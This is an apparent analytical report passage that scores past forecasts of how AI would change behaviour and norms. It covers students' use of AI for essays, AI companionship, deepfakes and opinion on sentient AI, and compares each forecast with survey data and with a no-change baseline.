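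The model can still overestimate the effect of use, because loneliness may lead a person both to start using a companion and to become more tolerant of companions. Dropout can also bias the results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached only 439 of them, or 37%, about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. A study that kept only continuing users would exclude these 108, who may include many of the people whose views became more negative.

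Random assignment avoids the first problem. Researchers could give a random half of a sample free access to a companion app and ask everyone a year later how acceptable they find it. They would have to compare all the people in each half, including those who ignored the offer, because the people who accept it are self-selected.

Such an experiment would need to be large. If free access raised use by 20 percentage points and use made a person 10 points more likely to approve, approval would differ by only 2 points between the two halves. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 people in each half.

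Rules with a cut-off offer an easier test. New York City's school ban on generative AI covers pupils up to 8th grade but not those in 9th. Pupils in the two grades are nearly the same age, so if their approval of AI was similar before the ban and diverged afterwards, the ban would be the likely cause. It would be hard to tell how the ban had this effect, because it reduces use but may also lead 8th graders to think worse of AI simply because they see that adults disapprove. Surveying pupils about both their own approval and what they think adults approve of would help to separate the two effects.

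## How past forecasts of norm change held up

We can score a forecast only if it includes a measure, a date and a number. "The college essay is dead" has none of these. If someone had forecast in November 2023 that by the end of 2025, 10% of British undergraduates would find it acceptable to hand in unedited AI text, we could score that forecast against HEPI's survey, which found that the share was 15%.

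A useful forecast should also be more accurate than a forecast of no change. The share in November 2023 was 3%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 12 percentage points and the invented forecast by 5. A forecast of 30% would have been right about the direction but missed by 15 points, which is worse than predicting no change. Dividing a forecast's error by the error of the no-change forecast gives a simple score, where below 1 is better than predicting no change. The invented forecast scores 0.42 and the 30% forecast scores 1.25.

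Few of the people who predicted how AI would change behaviour or norms gave a number, and those who did were mostly predicting use.

### The death of the essay

Two much-quoted forecasts about schoolwork appeared in *The Atlantic* within ten days of ChatGPT's release. One, *The College Essay Is Dead* (Marche, 2022), was published on 6 December 2022. Its headline can't be scored as a forecast, but the article predicted that academia would take ten years to face the new reality: two for students to work out the technology, three more for professors to recognise that students were using it, and another five for administrators to decide what to do about it, if anything.

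Students adopted AI on the timetable Marche forecast. By late 2024, more than four in five Middlebury students were using it, and nearly nine in ten of the British undergraduates Freeman polled had used it for assessed work. Marche did not say how many students had to use AI for his forecast to be correct, but these figures would meet almost any threshold. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by more than 70 percentage points at Middlebury.

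The rest of academia moved much faster than Marche expected. He predicted that professors would not notice students using the technology until late 2027, but teachers were finding essays written by ChatGPT the same winter he made the forecast. He predicted that administrators would not decide what to do until 2032, which implied no change from them in the first five years, but within three months the University of Hong Kong had banned AI tools. It lifted that February 2023 ban by August.

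Marche's five years may still prove about right if "decide" means settle on a lasting policy rather than just react. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT, relented, and then imposed a new ban on younger pupils. In the UK, only 36% of students feel their institution encourages them to use AI, according to HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), the web summary of Stephenson and Armstrong's report. But nearly two-thirds of the same students say that assessment has changed significantly in response to AI, as Advance HE reports, so universities have already done a good deal.

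Herman, a teacher at a small school in Berkeley, California, published the second forecast, *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English* (2022), three days after Marche's. The Washington Examiner's *No, artificial intelligence is not the end of high school English* replied that what was happening was "not terribly new". No survey could settle their disagreement because neither article specifies what the end of English would look like. American pupils still take English and still write essays, some with a lot of help from AI.

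Herman changed his mind before any data could have prompted him to. In his August 2023 follow-up, *ChatGPT Could Spur the Rebirth of High-School English*, he recalled his earlier prediction and said that his classes would now centre on reading instead of writing. He welcomed the end of the compulsory essay. His changed judgement of a practice is closer to a change in norms than anything in Marche's timetable, but he is only one teacher.

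Marche also quotes Mike Sharples, a British professor who had a language model write a student essay and thought the technology might help students cheat, support teachers or encourage creativity. All three have happened, but the prediction deserves little credit because it ruled out few, if any, outcomes.

None of these writers predicted whether students or teachers would come to approve of AI essays. They were predicting behaviour and institutions.

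### Love with robots and friends made of text

David Levy, a British chess master who worked on AI, argued in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) that by about 2050, love with robots would be as normal as love between people. He also told an interviewer that Massachusetts would be the first place to legalise marriage to a robot, at around the same date. The marriage forecast is easy to check because Levy specified an event, a place and an approximate date. The broader forecast is harder to check because he did not say how anyone would tell that robot love had become normal.

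Neither forecast is due for more than twenty years. Levy was writing in 2007 about 2050, and in spring 2026, 78% of Americans told YouGov that they could "definitely not" have a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Nobody asked the question in 2007, so we don't know whether attitudes have moved towards his forecast. Levy was also thinking of machines with bodies, while the companions people have become attached to are mostly text on a phone, so he could be wrong about the technology and still right about the attachment.

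Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar prediction without a date. In a podcast interview in spring 2025, he said that AI companions carry a "stigma" for now, but that society would "find the vocabulary" to explain why people who turn to them are "rational", 404 Media reported. In the passage that FlowingData (2025) transcribes, he argued from demand, saying that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen. The Independent adds that he expected the relationships to become more sophisticated as chatbots learn about their users.

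Meta makes chatbots, so Zuckerberg has an interest in the stigma fading. That doesn't make his forecast wrong, but it is a reason to check it against data, and there is no direct measure of the stigma. The closest available test is a pair of YouGov polls, in which the share of Americans who said they could "definitely not" form a deep emotional bond with an AI companion went from 61% in October 2025 to 59% in spring 2026, a change within sampling error. The polls were only about six months apart, and the question measured respondents' own willingness, not stigma.

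Someone who believes Zuckerberg could easily make the forecast checkable by predicting, for example, that the 61% will fall to 50% by October 2027. With samples the size of YouGov's, chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than about 3 points, so a fall of 11 points would be easy to detect.

### LEAP's fifteen per cent

The best-specified forecast about any of the four behaviours comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

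LEAP asked experts what proportion of US adults would report using AI for companionship at least once a day. The experts saw a baseline of 6%, from AP-NORC's July 2025 poll. For each date, they gave a median forecast, a low figure that they thought the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 25% chance of exceeding.

| Daily use of AI for companionship, US adults (%) | 1 Jan 2028 | 1 Jan 2031 | 1 Jan 2041 |
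|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expert's low figure | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Median expert forecast | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Typical expert's high figure | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| No change | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Outcome above which the median beats no change | 8 | 10.5 | 18 |

(The last row is the midpoint between the forecast and 6%.)

The median forecast for the start of 2031, which Murphy and colleagues call 2030, is two and a half times the 2025 level. Superforecasters gave about the same forecasts as the experts, while the public expected only 20% by 2040.

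We can't score these forecasts yet because the first forecast date is more than a year away. Polls from 2026 suggest that the score will depend on which question the pollster asks. LEAP's rules accept a nationally representative poll about daily use of AI for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships", but none of the 2026 polls asked about daily use. In AP-NORC's poll, 16% had ever used AI for companionship and 6% did so daily, or three in eight of those who had ever used it. Applying that ratio to the 2026 figures gives a rough idea of the result under each definition.

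| 2026 poll | What it counted | Share (%) | Implied daily share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10 | 4 |
| YouGov | Have talked with AI for company | 14 | 5 |
| Elon University (2026) | Did any of seven things with a chatbot, including entertainment, in six months | 27 | 10 |

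Under the first definition, daily companionship is well below LEAP's baseline, and the experts' forecasts look far too high. Under the last, it has already reached the median forecast for the start of 2028. The three-in-eight ratio is a crude assumption, since people who use chatbots for fun may do so more often than people who use them when lonely. But no plausible ratio would close a gap of nearly seven to one.

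The forecast's rules make the problem worse. The baseline AP-NORC poll asked about "companionship" and left respondents to define it, but a later poll may qualify by asking about emotional support. In Pew's survey, the share is 4% for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, which is 2.5 times as high. The median expert expects the same growth by 2030, so a change of wording alone could produce all of it.

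If no suitable poll exists, the institute will survey at least 1,000 adults itself, copying earlier wording as closely as possible. This would be the fairest test. For a result near 8%, the margin of error would be about 1.7 points, so the survey could distinguish 6% from 10% but could not reliably show whether the true figure was above or below 8%.

LEAP also collected the experts' reasons, which included forecasts about norms. Experts who gave high figures tended to expect stigma to decline as companionship became part of ordinary apps and devices. Those who gave low figures expected lasting cultural resistance, and one thought that people might see relying on AI "as a kind of failure". But LEAP did not ask the panel to forecast approval. If 15% of adults use AI for company every day in 2030, the experts who expected stigma to fade will look right even if those users are ashamed of it.

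Some of the high forecasts assume that norms will shift as younger generations replace older ones. One expert expected use to rise quickly as children who had talked to Siri and Alexa all their lives grew up seeing such conversations as natural. Polls from 2026 only partly fit this argument. Americans under 30 use chatbots for support more than older people do, but they are also the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people.

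Anyone who scores these forecasts in 2028 should use the original paper, because summaries can misstate them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that experts expect 10% of adults to "use an AI companion" daily by 2027, which sounds like a dedicated app such as Replika, but the question was about using any AI for companionship. It also gives the experts' forecast for the share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030 as 80%, where Murphy and colleagues report 18%. Secondary sources can misreport outcomes too. Advance HE reports that the share of British undergraduates using AI for assessed work rose from 51% to 94% in a year, but HEPI's own figure for the earlier year is 88%.

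### What familiarity with deepfakes would do

In one of the best-known early warnings, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued in 2018 that as the public learned how easily video can be faked, guilty people would find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings. They called this the liar's dividend. Others warned that people would get tired of trying to tell real from fake and give up.

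These forecasts concern how exposure affects belief, not whether people would come to tolerate making a sexual image of a classmate. They also lack a date and a number, and there is no 2018 baseline for how readily people accepted "it's a deepfake" as an excuse. In April 2026, 31% of Americans thought they could always or usually tell a real voice from an AI one, which suggests that the conditions for the liar's dividend exist but does not show that liars have benefited from it.

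Victims may also benefit, since a fake nude may frighten them less if people doubt every picture. The 2018 warnings did not address the separate question of whether this leads people to judge the makers less harshly.

If someone were willing to forecast that familiarity will make people more tolerant, the forecast could be scored quickly. For example, they could predict that Americans' average agreement that people "shouldn't get upset" about a fake video will rise from 1.8 out of 7, which Umbach and colleagues measured in mid-2023, to 2.0 by 2028.

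### Predictions sealed before the survey

The Sentience Institute studies moral concern for AI. Before it surveyed 1,232 Americans in late 2021, four of its researchers wrote down what they expected to find, which none of the forecasters above had done. For each of 82 of the 86 questions, they gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*).

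The Sentience Institute reports that 53 of 77 results fell within the ranges researchers had forecast. If the researchers had judged their own uncertainty correctly, about 62 would have. Of the 24 results outside the ranges, 18 were higher than the researchers expected and 6 were lower.

The researchers were somewhat overconfident, and their forecasts were usually too low. Members of Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, did no better. For two weeks in March 2022, before the results were public, they predicted answers to five of the questions and underestimated four. The public gave more support than they expected both to banning the development of sentient AI and to giving sentient AI legal rights. It was also more worried about AI's threat to future people and attached more importance to AI welfare. The forecasters overestimated how many people believe that sentient AI is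 possible, since many respondents weren't sure.

The forecasters underestimated both sympathy for AI and hostility to it. They may have expected people to have weaker views on a strange topic. Or respondents may tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, in which case forecasters need to account for that tendency as well as people's opinions.

These predictions were about the level of opinion at one moment, and there was no earlier survey to base a no-change forecast on. For the second survey, in 2023, forecasters could have used the 2021 answers. Pauketat and colleagues found few significant changes, so a forecaster who predicted the same answers as in 2021 would have been close to right about most of them, even though ChatGPT was released in between.

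| Forecast | Made | What it specified | Outcome by late 2026 | Against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marche: students work out AI in two years | Dec 2022 | Date | Most were using it by late 2024 | Better |
| Marche: professors notice by 2027, administrators decide by 2032 | Dec 2022 | Dates | Both responded in 2023 | No better in 2023 |
| Herman: the end of high-school English | Dec 2022 | Nothing | Herman reversed it in 2023 | Cannot be scored |
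| Levy: love with robots is normal by about 2050 | 2007 | Date | 78% of Americans rule it out for themselves | Not due |
| Zuckerberg: the stigma of AI companions fades | Spring 2025 | Nothing | No measurable change in willingness | Cannot be scored |
| Murphy and colleagues: 10% use AI daily for companionship by 2028 | 2025 | Measure, date, number | Roughly 1.5% to 10%, depending on definition | Not due |
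| Chesney and Citron: the liar's dividend | 2018 | Nothing | No baseline | Cannot be scored |
| Sentience Institute: 77 survey results | 2021 | Measure, date, number | 53 inside the ranges, 18 higher, 6 lower | No earlier survey |
| Metaculus: five results from the same survey | Mar 2022 | Measure, date, number | 4 higher, 1 lower | No earlier survey |

The table includes no numerical forecast of a change in approval of any of the four behaviours whose target date has passed.

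### No change is a hard forecast to beat

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments that tested how well social scientists predict social change. Teams received more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party, and racial and gender bias. They then predicted each measure for every month of the year from May 2020. The first tournament had 86 teams, and the second, which began six months later with newer data, had 120.

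The organisers scored each forecast with a more careful version of the ratio used above, the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = average size of the forecast's errors ÷ average size of the past month-to-month change

A team that missed by 3 points on average, in a series that usually moved 2 points a month, would score 1.5. The social scientists' average score was worse than 1 for nine of the 12 measures in the first tournament and eight in the second.

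The pandemic explains part of this, because the errors came from its first year and the month-to-month changes came mostly from calmer times, which made a score above 1 likely. But the organisers also compared the teams with three simple methods that predicted the same months: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those in the past) and a straight-line trend. The social scientists beat all three on only one of 12 measures in the first tournament and five in the second. Over the first tournament as a whole, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public. Only one of the best teams in the first tournament was among the winners of the second, so much of the success was probably luck.

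Teams were more accurate when they had expertise in the subject, drew on several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. Those who wrote about AI essays in December 2022 had no past data, because nobody had been asking students about chatbots. This is a reason to judge their forecasts leniently, but they should also have claimed less.

Past data can also mislead forecasters. The share of Americans who said that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Continuing that trend would have given a forecast of about 27% for 2026, and assuming no change would have given 31%. The actual figure was 39%, so a forecaster who ignored the two later surveys and used the 2023 figure would have been off by one point.

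People's sense of how opinion moves may also be faulty. *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change* (Mastroianni and Dana, 2022) compared Americans' guesses about past shifts in opinion with decades of poll results. The guesses were wrong on most issues. People tended to overestimate how much attitudes had liberalised, largely because they imagined the past as more conservative than it was. The study tested memory rather than prediction, but anyone who reasons that the public always comes round in the end, as it did on IVF or online dating, is relying on that kind of memory and is likely to expect too much change.

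### Did forecasts of approval err the other way?

Forecasts of AI itself have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own to LEAP, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The largest misses were in mathematics. The typical AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a major open problem until about 2054, but Todd reports that it had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026.

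Some forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at predictions for 2025 from people who were mostly early in AI careers and worried about AI's risks. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly close. Todd's list includes an example that matters more here. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, although AI capability, revenue and use exceeded predictions.

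It is unclear whether approval follows the same pattern, with forecasters expecting too little from the technology and too much from public opinion. Levy's and Zuckerberg's forecasts fit so far, since both expect acceptance to grow and willingness to have an AI partner or friend has barely moved, but one forecast isn't due yet and the other can't be scored. The Sentience Institute's predictions have been scored and were mostly too low, although they concerned moral views about AI and not the four behaviours.

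A better test uses the common expectation that approval of a behaviour rises as more people do it. HEPI's surveys let us turn this into a forecast. For each use of AI, we take the share of British undergraduates who accepted it in November 2023 and add the number of percentage points by which actual use rose over the next two years. This favours the expectation, because a real forecaster would have had to guess how much use would grow.

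| Use of AI for assessed work | Accepted, Nov 2023 (%) | Forecast if approval follows use (%) | Accepted, Dec 2025 (%) | Error of that forecast | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 66 | 91 | 58 | 33 too high | 8 too high |
| Summarising an article | 53 | 78 | 50 | 28 too high | 3 too high |
| Suggesting research ideas | 54 | 69 | 46 | 23 too high | 8 too high |
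| AI text, edited by the student | 17 | 29 | 23 | 6 too high | 6 too low |
| AI text, edited with a digital tool | 7 | 19 | 22 | 3 too low | 15 too low |
| AI text, unedited | 3 | 12 | 15 | 3 too low | 12 too low |
| Average size of error | | | | 16 | 9 |

A forecast that approval would follow use would have been nearly twice as inaccurate as a forecast of no change. It fails on the three uses that most students already accepted, where approval fell as use rose. Part of that fall may come from HEPI's longer list of options. But even if approval had not fallen, the forecast would have been 15 points too high for research ideas and more than 20 points too high for the other two uses.

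The same reasoning worked well for AI-written text. Use of unedited text rose by 9 points and approval by 12, so anyone who expected greater use to bring greater approval would have been close, while anyone who expected the norm against using such text to hold would have been wrong. Forecasts of approval would therefore have been too high for the respectable uses, which had little approval left to gain, and too low for the disreputable ones.

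A forecast of no change underestimated use for all six activities, by 16 points on average. For approval, it was too high for three activities and too low for the other three, so its overall average was close to the outcome (33% against 36%) even though it missed the rises and falls for individual activities. It would have been more accurate for approval among American teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT. Their approval of using it for research, maths and essays barely moved from 2023 to 2024, while the share of all teenagers who had used it for schoolwork doubled from 13% to 26%.

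LEAP is well placed to produce the first proper forecast of a norm because it already asks hundreds of people the same kind of question every month and has dates and rules for settling the answers. It could ask the panel to predict what share of Americans will say, in a named poll in 2028, that most people would think less of someone with an AI partner. Experts who disagree about whether the stigma will last would then have to give numerical predictions.
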